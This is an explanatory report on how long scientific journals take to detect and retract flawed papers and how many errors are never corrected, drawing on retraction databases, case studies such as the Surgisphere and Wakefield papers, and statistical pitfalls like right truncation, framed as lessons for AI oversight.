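# How quickly institutions correct errors, and what that means for AI oversight

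## What counts as a correction, and which times to measure

Institutional error correction means finding mistakes in what an organisation has published or approved, announcing them, and getting people to stop relying on them. Scientific journals issue correction and retraction notices, encyclopaedias revise entries, and manufacturers recall products. Because journals date their notices and keep them public, science is a convenient place to measure how long correction takes and how often it doesn't happen.

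AI oversight, the work of finding and stopping harmful errors by AI systems, is a newer field with the same problem. It falls to developers, to outside evaluators such as the UK government's AI Security Institute, and to regulators such as the European Commission's AI Office. They can insist on a prior check, meaning a test or approval that a system must pass before anyone uses it, or they can depend on later correction, which means letting the system into use and fixing errors as people find them. Some later correction is unavoidable because no test anticipates everything, so overseers need to know when they can rely on it. Waiting does little harm if errors come to light within days and users take notice, but much more if half of the errors never come to light.

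The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, had planned to release a report on correcting the scientific record on 19 November 2026, but held it back after learning that some references gave authors' first names wrongly. According to the National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report on Maintaining the Reliability* (2026), staff had verified the citations earlier in the year, but then added references while revising the text after peer review, and nobody ran a final verification. The corrected report came out on 24 November. The check had covered only an earlier version of the report, which left errors to be corrected later. The same gap can open when a developer updates an AI system after testing it.

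### Errors and the notices that mark them

Medical editors define an error narrowly. *Corrections and Version Control*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), asks for corrections of factual errors that someone should have recognised at the time of publication. It leaves matters of debate and evolving science to letters or new papers. On that definition, a careful study that drew a false conclusion from an unlucky sample contains no error, but it can still mislead a doctor who relies on it. Measuring how well a literature corrects itself requires a wider definition, in which an error is any published claim that is false or that its evidence does not support, even if the researchers did nothing wrong. The choice of definition affects every measured correction rate, because counting more things as errors lowers the fraction that journals correct.

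A correction is an official act that marks a published claim, or a system in use, as wrong and identifies its replacement. Journals often use the word only for small repairs. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines and Issues Guidance on Expressions* describes these as repairs to small errors that don't change the conclusions and aren't linked to misconduct. That criterion comes from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body whose rules most large publishers have agreed to follow.

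A retraction is a journal's notice that readers should no longer rely on a published paper. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a standards document for publishers, explicitly defines the term to cover honest mistakes as well as fraud. A retraction is a correction that usually withdraws a claim without replacing it. The medical editors allow a journal to retract a paper and republish a repaired version if the error was honest and the new version passes a new review.

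An expression of concern does not count as a correction, because an editor issues it to draw attention to possible problems without committing the journal to a verdict. COPE recommends one when an investigation will take several months, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. The notice can stay in place permanently if nobody resolves the doubts.

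Anyone can start this process. A reader can write to the editor, an author can ask for a retraction, or a university can pass on the findings of an inquiry. The journal makes the decision. Universities decide whether their staff committed misconduct, and the National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions* recommends keeping the two reviews separate while the people running them share information. An editor needs to know whether a paper is reliable, which is often easier to establish than whether somebody meant to deceive.

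Replication happens outside this process. Replicating a study means testing its claim again with new data, while reproducing it means repeating the original analysis on the original data. Any researcher with the money and skill can do either, and no editor has to approve the verdict. But the result is a separate paper, and the original stays in the journal unmarked even when the replication fails, so replication projects are a way to estimate how many errors never receive a notice. Clancy points out in *Does Science Self-Correct?* that researchers still disagree about what counts as a failed replication.

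Much of the evidence comes from two public records, the Retraction Watch Database and PubPeer. The Retraction Watch Database is the most comprehensive public catalogue of retractions. Crossref, where publishers register permanent identifiers for their papers, has owned it since 2023. In *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, Oppenlaender (2026) extracted the database's 49,268 entries for ten publishers. Of these, 46,087 were retractions and only 790 were corrections in the journals' narrow sense, so studies built on the database reveal almost nothing about small fixes. PubPeer is a website where readers discuss published papers (Mother Jones, *Why Are So Many Studies Being Retracted?*). A dated comment there can show that somebody had spotted a problem long before the journal acted.

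### Three times in the life of an error

The delay between publishing an error and being rid of it has three parts. Detection time runs from publication, or from the release of a system, to the first credible report of the error. Decision time runs from that report to the official correction. Uptake time runs from the correction until people and systems stop relying on the error. Each part depends on different people. Outsiders with access to the data can shorten detection, while editors are supposed to control the decision. Uptake depends on everyone who read, cited or taught the claim or built it into software before the correction, and most of them will never see the correction.

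Public data rarely let researchers separate detection time from decision time. Journals do not usually disclose when they learned of a problem, according to *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误* (文, 2026), a Chinese news report on the National Academies study. Researchers can compute only the interval from publication to retraction, which combines the two. A long interval may mean that nobody noticed the problem for years or that an editor failed to act on a complaint for years, and these call for very different remedies.

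Official targets mostly concern decision time. COPE asks editors to publish a retraction notice as soon as possible once they are convinced that a paper is seriously flawed, but it sets no deadline. Its chair, Nancy Chescheir, told Retraction Watch that the time needed to reach a decision varies too widely to set one. Andrew Grey, who has identified many faulty papers, called COPE's wording too vague and said that publishing a notice can take many months even after the decision to retract. The National Academies now propose that editors assess a concern within 4 weeks of learning of it, publish a final or interim notice or be settling the outcome by 12 weeks, and resolve most cases by 25 weeks.

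The share corrected is the fraction of all errors of a given kind that ever receive an official correction, and none of these times measures it. One institution can correct errors faster than another yet correct a smaller share of them. Suppose journals A and B each publish 1,000 faulty papers on the same day. The editors of A retract ten of them after a month and ignore the rest, while the editors of B retract 600 after two years. Journal A is twenty-four times as fast, but after ten years its faulty papers have stood uncorrected for a combined total of about 9,900 paper-years, against 5,200 for B.

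In Oppenlaender's data, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes computer science, took a median of 189 days to retract a paper, while PLoS, a publisher of open-access journals, took 1,568. But 347 of ACM's 354 retractions fall in a single quarter of 2021, when it withdrew two conference proceedings. Its first retraction in the database dates from 2020, although its digital library goes back to 1997, and the database holds no ACM retraction for plagiarism out of about 626,000 publications. ACM may have handled such cases privately, since it keeps a non-public archive of removed works. If it didn't, the 189-day median describes one clean-up and leaves out the errors nobody handled. PLoS was slow across a wide range of faults. Nobody knows how many faulty papers either publisher has issued, so the share corrected is unknown for both.

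Recent errors also make correction look faster than it is. A database downloaded today contains last year's errors only if somebody corrected them quickly, because the slow corrections have not happened yet. Statisticians call this right truncation.

### Two papers in *The Lancet*

*The Lancet*, a British medical journal, has supplied both a very fast retraction and a notoriously slow one.

| | Surgisphere paper | Wakefield paper |
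|---|---|---|
| Publication | 22 May 2020 | February 1998 |
| First credible report of the error | about 28 May 2020 | early 2004 |
| Official correction | 4 June 2020 | 2 February 2010 |
| Detection time | about 6 days | about 6 years |
| Decision time | about 7 days | about 6 years |
| Uptake time | none for the WHO trial; about a month for the journal's own editorial | still running among some campaigners after the retraction |

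The 2020 paper used what its authors believed was a multinational registry of hospital patients, held by a company called Surgisphere. It suggested that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that doctors were trying against COVID-19, did not help patients and might harm them. The World Health Organization (WHO) paused its trials of the drug as a result, according to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Authors retract Lancet study indicating hydroxychloroquine was linked with higher death rates*. Objections followed almost at once. Nearly 150 doctors signed an open letter questioning the conclusions, the Lincoln Daily News reported, and the journal corrected some wrong location data but did not fix the main problem. MORU, a tropical medicine research unit linked to Oxford University, describes a week of growing concern before the retraction on 4 June, which puts the first credible report at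 around 28 May. The editors published an expression of concern on 2 June, according to DocWire News.

*Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, 2020; the archived copy is dated 5 June) shows how the decision came so quickly. Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, three of the paper's four authors, had commissioned outside reviewers to audit the database. Surgisphere, whose founder was the fourth author, refused to hand over the full dataset, citing client agreements and confidentiality. The reviewers withdrew, and the three authors asked for a retraction because they could no longer vouch for the data; nobody had to prove that the data were false. A second paper based on Surgisphere data, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 1 May, was retracted on the same day as the first, so an error from the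 same source lasted 34 days in that journal.

Institutions responded to the problems with the paper at different speeds. The WHO restarted the halted part of its trial earlier in the week of the retraction because of concerns about the data, Pharmaceutical Technology reported. Its staff had followed the dispute and did not need the retraction notice. *The Lancet* took a month after retracting the paper to retract and replace an accompanying editorial that had repeated the paper's warning about heart risks (Retraction Watch, *A month after Surgisphere paper retraction, Lancet retracts, replaces hydroxychloroquine editorial*, 2020). The retraction did not settle whether the drug worked, which had to be tested in the randomised trials that the paper had disrupted.

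The 1998 paper, by Andrew Wakefield and twelve co-authors, described twelve children with bowel disease and developmental regression. The parents of eight of them associated the regression with the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). When the error was detected is a matter of judgement. *The Lancet* printed a commentary urging caution alongside the paper, so one could argue that detection was immediate and the decision took all twelve years, although the commentary did not expose the false statements for which the journal eventually withdrew the paper. *Lancet retracts 12-year-old article linking autism to MMR vaccines* (Eggertson, 2010) recounts that allegations about the conduct of the study reached the journal in 2004. By then, both the selection of the children and the ethical approval were in dispute.

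The journal asked Wakefield's employer, the Royal Free hospital, to investigate, and the hospital said it was entirely satisfied. On 3 March 2004 ten of the thirteen authors withdrew the interpretation that linked the vaccine to autism, in a statement reproduced in Deer's *Media investigation forces retractions of sham vaccine research*, but the paper stayed in the record. Richard Horton, the editor, later said that he lacked the evidence to retract it until the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, finished its inquiry. The council's panel gave its judgment on 28 January 2010. Five days later the Editors of The Lancet (2010) withdrew the paper in *Retraction—Ileal-lymphoid-nodular hyperplasia, non-specific colitis, and pervasive developmental disorder in children*, saying that its claims of consecutive referral and ethics committee approval were false.

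The journal spent nearly all of the six-year decision time waiting for someone else's inquiry. The burden of proof explains much of the difference from the 2020 Surgisphere case, where the company had to show its data to avoid a retraction, while Wakefield's critics had to prove to a disciplinary panel that his claims were false. Under COPE's current guidance, editors should not delay a retraction to wait for the outcome of an institutional investigation.

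The damage began well before the paper's retraction in 2010. British health officials attributed a large measles outbreak in 2008 and 2009 to a drop in MMR vaccination, and Eggertson found parents' groups still defending Wakefield after the retraction. Other researchers had stopped believing in the link between the vaccine and autism years before the retraction, because studies had found none. Uptake time for the same error can therefore be negative among specialists and have no visible end among the public.

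### Does science correct itself?

The belief that such cases are eventually corrected has respectable origins. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce held that truth is the opinion on which all who investigate will ultimately agree. He thought inquiry could go wrong at any point but would correct its own mistakes if people carried it far enough. In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described a social mechanism for such correction. He included organised scepticism among the norms governing scientists, meaning the shared expectation that they suspend judgement and examine every claim against the evidence, whoever makes it.

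Peirce's claim concerns the long run, so a correction that takes twelve years, or even a century, is compatible with it. Merton described what scientists expect of one another, but that doesn't establish whether anyone has the time, data or incentive to check each other's work. John Ioannidis argued in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* (2012) that a false finding stands if nobody tests it again, and that biased retests can entrench it, so a field's credibility may fall over time as well as rise. In *Where Are the Self-Correcting Mechanisms in Science?* (2022), Simine Vazire and Alex Holcombe judged the usual safeguards, peer review and institutional committees, inadequate. They wanted a field to be called self-correcting only if outsiders can observe signs of it, such as open data and published criticism.

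A paper may go uncorrected even when its author wants to correct it. Marc Tessier-Lavigne, a neuroscientist who later became president of Stanford University, tried in 2015 and 2016 to correct papers in *Cell* and *Science*. *Cell* decided that no correction was necessary, and *Science* agreed to publish his corrections but did not, according to the investigating committee's report quoted in Scientific American's *Science Corrects Itself, Right?*. The committee also faulted him for not pursuing the matter further.

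Defenders of self-correction can cite evidence that researchers respond to official corrections. Clancy reviews several studies in which scientists sharply cut their citations of retracted papers and grew warier of other work by the same authors. But these studies cover only papers that a journal had already retracted, and Tessier-Lavigne's corrections stalled before any notice appeared.

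## Timing how long a retraction takes

A retraction database gives each paper's publication and retraction dates. The interval between them includes both the time taken to detect the problem and the time taken to decide on a retraction. The average interval is easy to get wrong because a few very old cases raise it, and right truncation lowers it by leaving out papers that will be retracted later.

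### Averages, survival curves and hazard rates

Joëts and Mignon (2025), in *Slaying the Undead*, measured the time from publication to retraction for 25,480 research articles in the Retraction Watch Database. The mean was 1,045 days, or nearly three years, while the median was 640 days. The slowest retraction took 81 years, which adds as much to the mean as 46 retractions at the median time. The standard deviation was 1,225 days, which is larger than the mean. Since these times can't be negative, that is a sign of a long tail of slow retractions.

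The median time to retraction shows how long a typical retracted paper stood. The mean is a better guide to the total harm, because it includes every year that the slow cases spend in circulation.

A survival curve shows the whole pattern. Doctors use one to show what fraction of patients are still alive at each time after a diagnosis, and here a paper "survives" until a journal retracts it:

$$S(t) = \frac{\text{papers not yet retracted at time } t}{\text{papers at the start}}$$

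The median is the time $m$ at which the curve crosses one half, $S(m) = 0.5$. Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013), in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, built such a curve from 2,047 retracted papers in PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical research. They estimated that journals retract 35.2% of these papers within one year and 82.6% within five, so $S$ falls to 0.648 and then to 0.174. The median is about 20 months.

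The hazard rate is the chance that a paper which has lasted until now will fall in the next period:

$$h(t) = \frac{\text{papers retracted during period } t}{\text{papers still standing when period } t \text{ began}}$$

On those figures, the hazard of retraction is 35% in the first year. Of every hundred papers, 64.8 remain unretracted after that year, and journals retract 47.4 of them over the next four years, or about 28% of the remaining papers each year. A faulty paper's chance of being retracted in a given year therefore falls a little with age.

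These rates apply only to papers that journals eventually retract. Every paper on the list has a retraction date, so the curve showing the share not yet retracted has to reach zero. A curve for all faulty papers might level off far above zero. In a drug trial, doctors know which patients were alive when the study ended and can count them as survivors up to that date. A retraction database doesn't list faulty papers that haven't been retracted, so the calculation can't account for them.

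### How missing cases make correction look faster

Suppose a journal publishes 100 faulty papers every 1 January and never changes its habits. It retracts 40 of them after one year, 30 after three years and the last 30 after ten, so the true mean is 4.3 years. A researcher who downloads the journal's retractions on 1 July 2026 gets these results:

| Year of publication | Retractions in the download | Mean time | Median time |
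|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 100 | 4.3 years | 3 years |
| 2022 | 70 | 1.9 years | 1 year |
| 2024 | 40 | 1.0 year | 1 year |

Correction appears to have become four times as fast, although nothing has changed. The cause is right truncation. Comparing all the papers at the same age removes the effect, but using the median instead of the mean doesn't. If the researcher counts only retractions within two years of publication, every year in the table has 40, all made one year after publication, and the apparent improvement disappears.

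The best-known evidence that retraction has sped up may overstate the change, because recent papers had less time to be retracted before the data were collected. Steen and colleagues found that papers published up to 2002 took an average of 49.82 months to retract, against 23.82 months for papers published later. Daniele Fanelli, who studies scientific misconduct, called the result "very good news" in a comment quoted by Palmer in *Retractions Occurring More Quickly*. The search took place on 3 May 2012, so a paper from 2011 could have taken at most about 16 months to retract, while a paper from the 1980s could have taken decades. Steen and colleagues warned that journals might yet retract many of the recent papers, which would raise the later average.

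Grouping the same papers by year of retraction reversed the trend. The mean rose from 29.60 months for retractions up to 2002 to 33.81 months for those from 2003 to 2012. Grouping by retraction date avoids right truncation but has its own bias, because the mean rises whenever journals start retracting old papers, even if they are also handling new errors faster. Journals may well have been handling new errors faster, but the fall from 49.82 to 23.82 months by publication date doesn't measure how much faster.

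Steen and colleagues also estimated how many retractions were still to come. They divided the number already observed by the fraction that their curve predicted for papers of that age. Journals had retracted 151 papers published in 2010, and the curve gave a probability of 0.6841 after three years, so they expected 151 / 0.6841 = 221 retractions in total. That is probably too low, because papers from 2010 were on average only about 22 months old at the time of the search. At that age the curve was just above one half, which gives roughly 290 retractions. The curve is also based on truncated data and on the assumption that journals retract every paper that deserves it within 200 months.

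Larger and later studies have the same problem. In *Retractions in cancer research*, the average interval was almost 24 years for papers published before 1995, 7.3 years for those from 1995 to 2004 and 2.3 years for those from 2005 to 2014. The data end in 2015, so no interval in the last group could be much more than ten years. Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) found a median of about 21 years for papers published in 1992 and about two years for those of the last decade in *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*. They left out papers published after 2021 to allow time for slow retractions, and they interpreted the fall as faster detection.

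Truncation would also produce much of that fall. Their data come from October 2025, so a 2021 paper had had less than five years in which to be retracted, compared with 33 for a 1992 paper. The 21-year figure means that about half of the retractions of 1992 papers came after 2012, when journals were withdrawing far more papers of every age, so it doesn't measure how slowly editors worked in the 1990s. The two-year median fairly describes recent papers that journals have already retracted, but later retractions can only leave the median for those years the same or lengthen it. Joëts and Mignon's estimate that each later year of publication cuts the time to retraction by 7% has the same problem, because their sample stops in 2023 and contains only retracted papers.

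The distortion is worst soon after a burst of publishing. For early COVID-19 papers, *Inconsistent and incomplete retraction of published research* reports a median of 45.5 days across 14 journal articles, with a maximum of 217 days. *Unraveling Retraction Dynamics in COVID-19 Research* (2024), published after slow cases had more time to surface, reports a mean of 8.01 months. A mean and a median from different samples aren't directly comparable, but the later mean is longer than the earlier maximum.

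Indexing adds a smaller delay. For *What time-lag for a retraction search on PubMed?* (2014), Decullier, Huot and Maisonneuve searched PubMed every three months for retraction notices issued in 2008. The results did not stabilize until 35 months after the retractions. The discrepancies amounted to 6% of the notices, too few to explain a halving of the average.

Not every field shows a speed-up. *Retractions in Rheumatology* reports a median time to retraction of 21 months for 2000–2009, 16 for 2010–2019 and 17 for 2020–2023. The difference is well within chance, though only 18 retractions fall in the earliest period.

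### Which errors take longest

Fraud takes longer to correct than honest error in nearly every comparison. In Steen and colleagues' data, retraction took an average of 46.78 months for misconduct, compared with about 26 months each for error, plagiarism and duplicate publication. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) cites earlier studies with a narrower gap, 28.4 to 39.6 months for misconduct and 22.7 to 24.0 for unintentional mistakes. In rheumatology, the median was 18 months for misconduct and 13 for data errors.

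Joëts and Mignon used a statistical model to separate the effect of the kind of fault from other influences, such as region and publisher. Problems with data lengthened the time to retraction by 50.9% compared with papers that the database lists simply as withdrawn. Plagiarism lengthened it by 12.5%, while referencing errors shortened it by 16.6%. A formal investigation by the journal or publisher was associated with a further 15.9% increase. The pattern makes sense because an editor can confirm a bad reference by reading the paper, whereas proving that somebody invented data usually takes the original records, which the accused researcher holds.

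Serial offenders raise the average further. In the 2013 data, papers by authors with more than five retractions stood for an average of 52.36 months before retraction, compared with 28.03 months for everyone else's. When journals withdrew 69 papers by the anaesthetist Joachim Boldt and his associates in 2011, two-thirds of them were at least five years old. One discovery had led investigators back through his earlier work, so a rise in the average that year partly reflected more thorough checking.

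The evidence on fields and journals is weaker. Joëts and Mignon's working paper reports no significant differences between fields overall, but it compares each field with geography, which supplied only about five papers (0.02% of the sample), so even large differences could go undetected. According to *The long persistence of retracted 'zombie' papers* (2026), the version later published in *Research Policy* finds that biomedical and life-science papers are generally retracted faster than those in the social sciences and humanities.

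Joëts and Mignon found in the working paper that predatory publishers, which take authors' fees but skip proper peer review, retracted papers 23.8% faster than reputable ones. They suggest that outsiders can spot the faults in such papers more easily. They also report that subscription journals retracted papers 29.2% faster than open-access ones, but this is doubtful because they counted only 841 papers, about 3% of the sample, as coming from subscription journals, although most of the large publishers in the database sell subscriptions. Oppenlaender found that 2.4% of the retractions in his extract from the same database were marked as paywalled. The label probably records whether a reader has to pay to see the retraction notice.

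A journal's prestige predicts little about how quickly it retracts papers. Steen and colleagues found that journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite them, retracted fraudulent papers sooner, but impact factor explained only about 1% of the variation in timing. *A systematic review of ENT retractions* found that more prestigious journals were slower to retract ear, nose and throat research.

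### What a publisher's speed means

Differences between publishers are much larger than those between kinds of fault. Oppenlaender's 46,087 retractions give these times from publication to retraction:

| Publisher | Median, days | Middle half of retractions, days |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE | 41 | 29–60 |
| ACM | 189 | 189–189 |
| Hindawi | 480 | 378–621 |
| Elsevier | 558 | 139–1,368 |
| Springer Nature | 643 | 264–1,400 |
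| IOS Press | 651 | 386–1,092 |
| Taylor & Francis | 758 | 266–1,267 |
| SAGE | 818 | 422–1,217 |
| Wiley | 940 | 409–1,938 |
| PLoS | 1,568 | 512–2,865 |

IEEE, a professional society for engineers, made 99.2% of its retractions within a year, nearly all of them for conference papers. Oppenlaender takes this as evidence that large-scale retraction need not be slow, and he links it to a policy IEEE announced in 2019 of actively looking for faulty papers. But 9,526 of its 10,094 retractions carry notices with little or no information. Readers of these notices can't tell whether the data were false, the text was copied or the conference mishandled its reviews, so they can't judge which related papers to distrust. Joëts and Mignon found a similar pattern, with unexplained retractions coming 35.6% sooner than their baseline. Editors can finish sooner when they don't have to establish a reason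 or defend one in public.

Hindawi's retraction times reflect a clear-out of papers from paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated manuscripts. Investigators targeted these papers after Wiley bought Hindawi, and retractions spiked in 2022 and 2023. The time to retraction depended mainly on how old each paper was when the clear-out reached it, which is why the middle half of Hindawi's retraction times fall within about eight months of one another. A publisher will look faster if it runs a clear-out soon after a bad batch than if it works through a twenty-year backlog, whatever the quality of the investigation.

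This makes the PLoS median of more than four years hard to interpret. PLoS retracts papers for many reasons, most often doubts about data and duplicated images, and these cases take longer to settle than a compromised conference. PLoS may also be returning to older papers that other publishers leave alone. A publisher that refused to reopen anything older than two years could lower its median, but its readers would be worse off.

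The retraction date also doesn't show when journals first warned readers. Expressions of concern make up 15.4% of PLoS's entries in the database and 27.3% of SAGE's, but almost none of IEEE's, so some readers of the slower publishers knew of the doubts well before the retraction. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* reports that journals had published a correction or an expression of concern before retracting 40 of the papers. The retraction followed after a median of 8.9 months, and in one case after more than six years.

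### From complaint to decision

Measuring decision time separately requires knowing when the journal received the complaint. Shivantha, Au and colleagues (2025), in *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*, knew this because they made the complaints themselves. Between November 2017 and April 2024, they wrote to editors and publishers about 891 papers whose data looked untrustworthy, described the problems in detail and asked for an investigation under the COPE guidelines. They wrote again if they had heard nothing after six months.

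By the end of April 2024, journals had reached an outcome on 263 of the papers, or 30%. They retracted 152, issued expressions of concern for 75, corrected six and found no need to act on 30. The estimated median time to an outcome was 38 months, and only 13% of complaints led to one within a year. In 2023 a committee of the British House of Commons recommended that publishers assess and answer such concerns within two months.

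Shivantha and colleagues could estimate a median even though fewer than half of the cases had finished, because they had a list of the unfinished ones. They used the Kaplan–Meier method, which builds a survival curve and counts each pending complaint as undecided up to the last day of the study, just as a drug trial counts patients who are still alive. Slow cases therefore raise the estimate instead of disappearing from it. Even among the 83 older complaints, sent by the end of 2020, journals had still not settled 17 after more than three years.

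These complaints are not a random sample, since they came from one group of researchers, mostly concerned women's health, and in three-quarters of cases were about papers from Egypt. The group may have picked unusually difficult cases, but its complaints were seldom frivolous, as journals retracted or flagged 86% of the papers they decided on. The 38-month figure also counts expressions of concern, which do not settle a complaint. Journals had retracted or corrected only 158 of the 891 papers, so the wait for either is longer still.

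Four large publishers appear in both this study and Oppenlaender's:

| Publisher | Publication to retraction, median (Oppenlaender) | Complaint to outcome, median (Shivantha and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | 18 months | 42 months |
| Springer Nature | 21 months | 25 months |
| Taylor & Francis | 25 months | 28 months |
| Wiley | 31 months | 34 months |

At all four publishers, the median time from publication to retraction is shorter than the median time from complaint to retraction, although this is impossible for any single paper. The medians can differ this way because the retraction database holds only finished cases, many of them easy, while the complaints include those that editors have left undecided for years. Elsevier is the fastest of the four on one measure and the slowest on the other, so a ranking based on retraction dates is a poor guide to how a publisher will treat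 a complaint.

Many of the easy cases start with the authors, whose request leaves the editor with little to prove. *The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis* covers 884 retractions in clinical research. The median time from publication to retraction was one year, and authors started the process in at least 40% of cases.

Official inquiries take much longer. Investigations by the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research, took an average of 20 months between 2001 and 2010, and some lasted at least nine years, according to *A randomised investigation of journal responses to academic and journalist enquiry*. That average is more than two-fifths of the 46.78 months that misconduct cases took from publication to retraction in the 2013 data, and it excludes any time that a university or journal spent on the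 case. Delays can be far longer when nobody takes charge. In 2000, researchers pointed out that the side effects reported by the Japanese anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii varied implausibly little between groups of patients. Public confirmation of the fraud came in 2012, along with a recommendation to retract 183 of his trials.

In disputed cases like these, the decision usually takes years, even after a specific and well-founded complaint, and can account for most of the delay. But for many older papers, detection takes longer. Of the 891 papers in the women's health study, 157 dated from 2010 or earlier, so at least seven years passed before the group sent its first letter about any of them. Faster editors would have made no difference during those years, because the journals had not yet heard from the group.

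## Estimating how many errors are never corrected

Retraction times describe only the errors that journals corrected. To estimate how many they never correct, researchers can count how many papers already known to be flawed received an official notice, or they can test a sample of claims, whether or not anyone has complained about them. Counting notices misses every flaw that nobody has spotted. Testing can reveal those flaws, but a true claim can also fail a test.

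### Retractions as a share of all papers

Journals have retracted about 0.12% of the papers published in 2021, or roughly one in 830. Venturini and colleagues calculated this from a database of more than 107 million journal and conference papers, and found that the rate has doubled about every 5.6 years since 1992. It is the product of two fractions that nobody knows:

$$\frac{\text{retracted papers}}{\text{all papers}} = \frac{\text{flawed papers}}{\text{all papers}} \times \frac{\text{retracted papers}}{\text{flawed papers}}$$

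If 0.15% of papers deserved retraction, a retraction rate of 0.12% would mean journals had retracted four-fifths of them. The same rate would mean they had retracted one in fifty if 6% deserved it.

Comparisons between countries are just as ambiguous. Journals retract papers from China and India at about 4.5 times the world rate and papers from the United States at about a fifth of the world rate. Venturini and colleagues suggest that the recent flattening of the American rate may reflect stronger screening, but the rate would also flatten if fewer people were checking American papers.

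*The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong et al., 2025) partly separates the two fractions by comparing six neighbouring fields of RNA biology. In every field, journals issued errata, or notices of small corrections, for between 1.5% and 2.5% of papers, which suggests that people reread the papers in each field about equally closely. But retraction rates ranged from about 0.1% for CRISPR-Cas9, a gene-editing tool, to a peak of about 4% for microRNAs and cancer. The fields with more retractions therefore probably contain more bad papers, though the comparison can't show how many bad papers have not been retracted.

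### Papers already known to be flawed

Richardson and colleagues also assembled a sample in which nearly every paper looked like a candidate for retraction. They collected PubPeer comments reporting that two papers shared an image, linked the papers in each pair and kept only clusters of at least 30. That left 2,213 papers with 4,188 links between them. If several papers present the same photograph as the result of different experiments, the studies can't all have happened as described. Journals had retracted 34.1% of these papers, nearly 300 times the overall rate for 2021. About 1,460 had not been retracted.

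The data end in early 2024, when some journals were probably still investigating, so the final share will probably be higher. But the sample includes only papers that somebody had caught. Large clusters of shared images are typical of paper mills, and Richardson and colleagues report an expert consensus that the vast majority of paper-mill products remain undetected.

A more representative sample comes from Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist who checked the images in 20,621 biomedical papers and found inappropriate duplications in 782, or about 4%. She reported them to the journals, mostly in 2015, and has tracked the outcomes since. By 2019 journals had retracted 44 and corrected 196, she told Science Chronicle (2019). By April 2026 they had retracted 177, corrected 256 and attached expressions of concern to another 42, according to Retraction Watch's *10 years ago, Elisabeth Bik published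 a preprint heard around the world* (2026).

The share corrected therefore rose from 31% to 55%, and a study that stopped in 2019 would have missed nearly half of the corrections. In both periods, roughly 8% of the remaining papers without a notice received one in any given year. If that rate continues, a tenth of the 782 will still have no notice in the early 2040s, more than 25 years after Bik reported them. These should be easy cases to correct, because the evidence of duplication is in the published image.

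Many of the 782 papers needed only a correction. *Analysis and correction of inappropriate image duplication* reports that the journal *Molecular and Cellular Biology* checked 960 of its own papers and found duplicated images in 59. It corrected 41, retracted five and took no action on 13. Most of the duplications were mistakes in assembling figures, and the editors asked the authors for their original data before deciding what to do, as they explained in Retraction Watch's *35,000 papers may need to be retracted for image doctoring* (2018). But the five retractions are still 0.5% of the papers checked, about four times the rate at which journals have retracted papers from 2021 for any reason, although a molecular biology journal may not be typical of science as a whole.

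Elsevier's *Cytokine* responded very differently. Bik writes in Science Integrity Digest's *Is science self-correcting?* (2026) that she reported 30 papers to the journal in October 2015, and that it has since retracted two and corrected two. The other 26 are unchanged, including two with bands that appear to have been copied and pasted within the same photograph.

Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025), in *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, checked a whole research topic: animal studies of treatments for early brain injury after bleeding around the brain. They had set out to review these studies, but grew suspicious because hundreds of compounds seemed to work in animals while no treatment worked in patients. Using image-matching software and checking by eye, they found image problems in 243 of 608 papers (40%), and began posting them publicly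 in August 2023. By the end of July 2025, journals had corrected 55 of the papers and retracted 19. Nine of the corrected papers still had unresolved or newly discovered problems.

Only 12 of those 74 corrections and retractions were unrelated to the team's findings. Without the team's check, journals would have corrected or retracted about 5% of the flawed papers instead of 30%. Few topics get such a check, so 5% may be closer to the rate in the rest of the literature, though this topic had an unusually high rate of faults.

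| Sample | Flawed papers | Retracted | Corrected | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bik's screen, by 2019 | 782 | 44 | 196 | 31% |
| Bik's screen, by 2026 | 782 | 177 | 256 | 55% |
| *Molecular and Cellular Biology*, its own check | 59 | 5 | 41 | 78% |
| *Cytokine*, by 2026 | 30 | 2 | 2 | 13% |
| Brain-injury studies in animals, by 2025 | 243 | 19 | 55 | 30% |
| Women's health complaints, by 2024 | 891 | 152 | 6 | 18% |

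The women's health figure comes from Shivantha and colleagues' complaints to journals, and it is low partly because most of the complaints were recent. Of the 83 papers they had reported by the end of 2020, journals had retracted 41 (49%) by April 2024.

### Why many reports lead nowhere

Journals respond far more often when an official body has already established the facts. *How do journals deal with problematic articles* (Ortega and Delgado-Quirós, 2023) cites two studies of papers that official inquiries had found fraudulent. Journals published notices for 73% of the papers in one and 83% in the other. The figure for anonymous complaints on a specialised blog was 23%.

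Ortega and Delgado-Quirós found something similar on PubPeer. They sorted 17,244 papers by the content of the comments and judged that 14,290 faced allegations serious enough to warrant a notice. Journals had issued one for 21.5% of those. The seriousness of the alleged fault made little difference: journals issued notices for 20.5% of papers accused of manipulation and 21.1% of those with honest errors. Some of the allegations must be wrong, and editors may never have seen others, so journals probably act on more than 21.5% of the genuine errors that reach them.

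Even when editors reply to a complaint, they may take it no further. In *A randomised investigation of journal responses to academic and journalist enquiry*, ten of twelve journals answered questions about suspect trials. Three said they would be in touch again, but none did so within five months.

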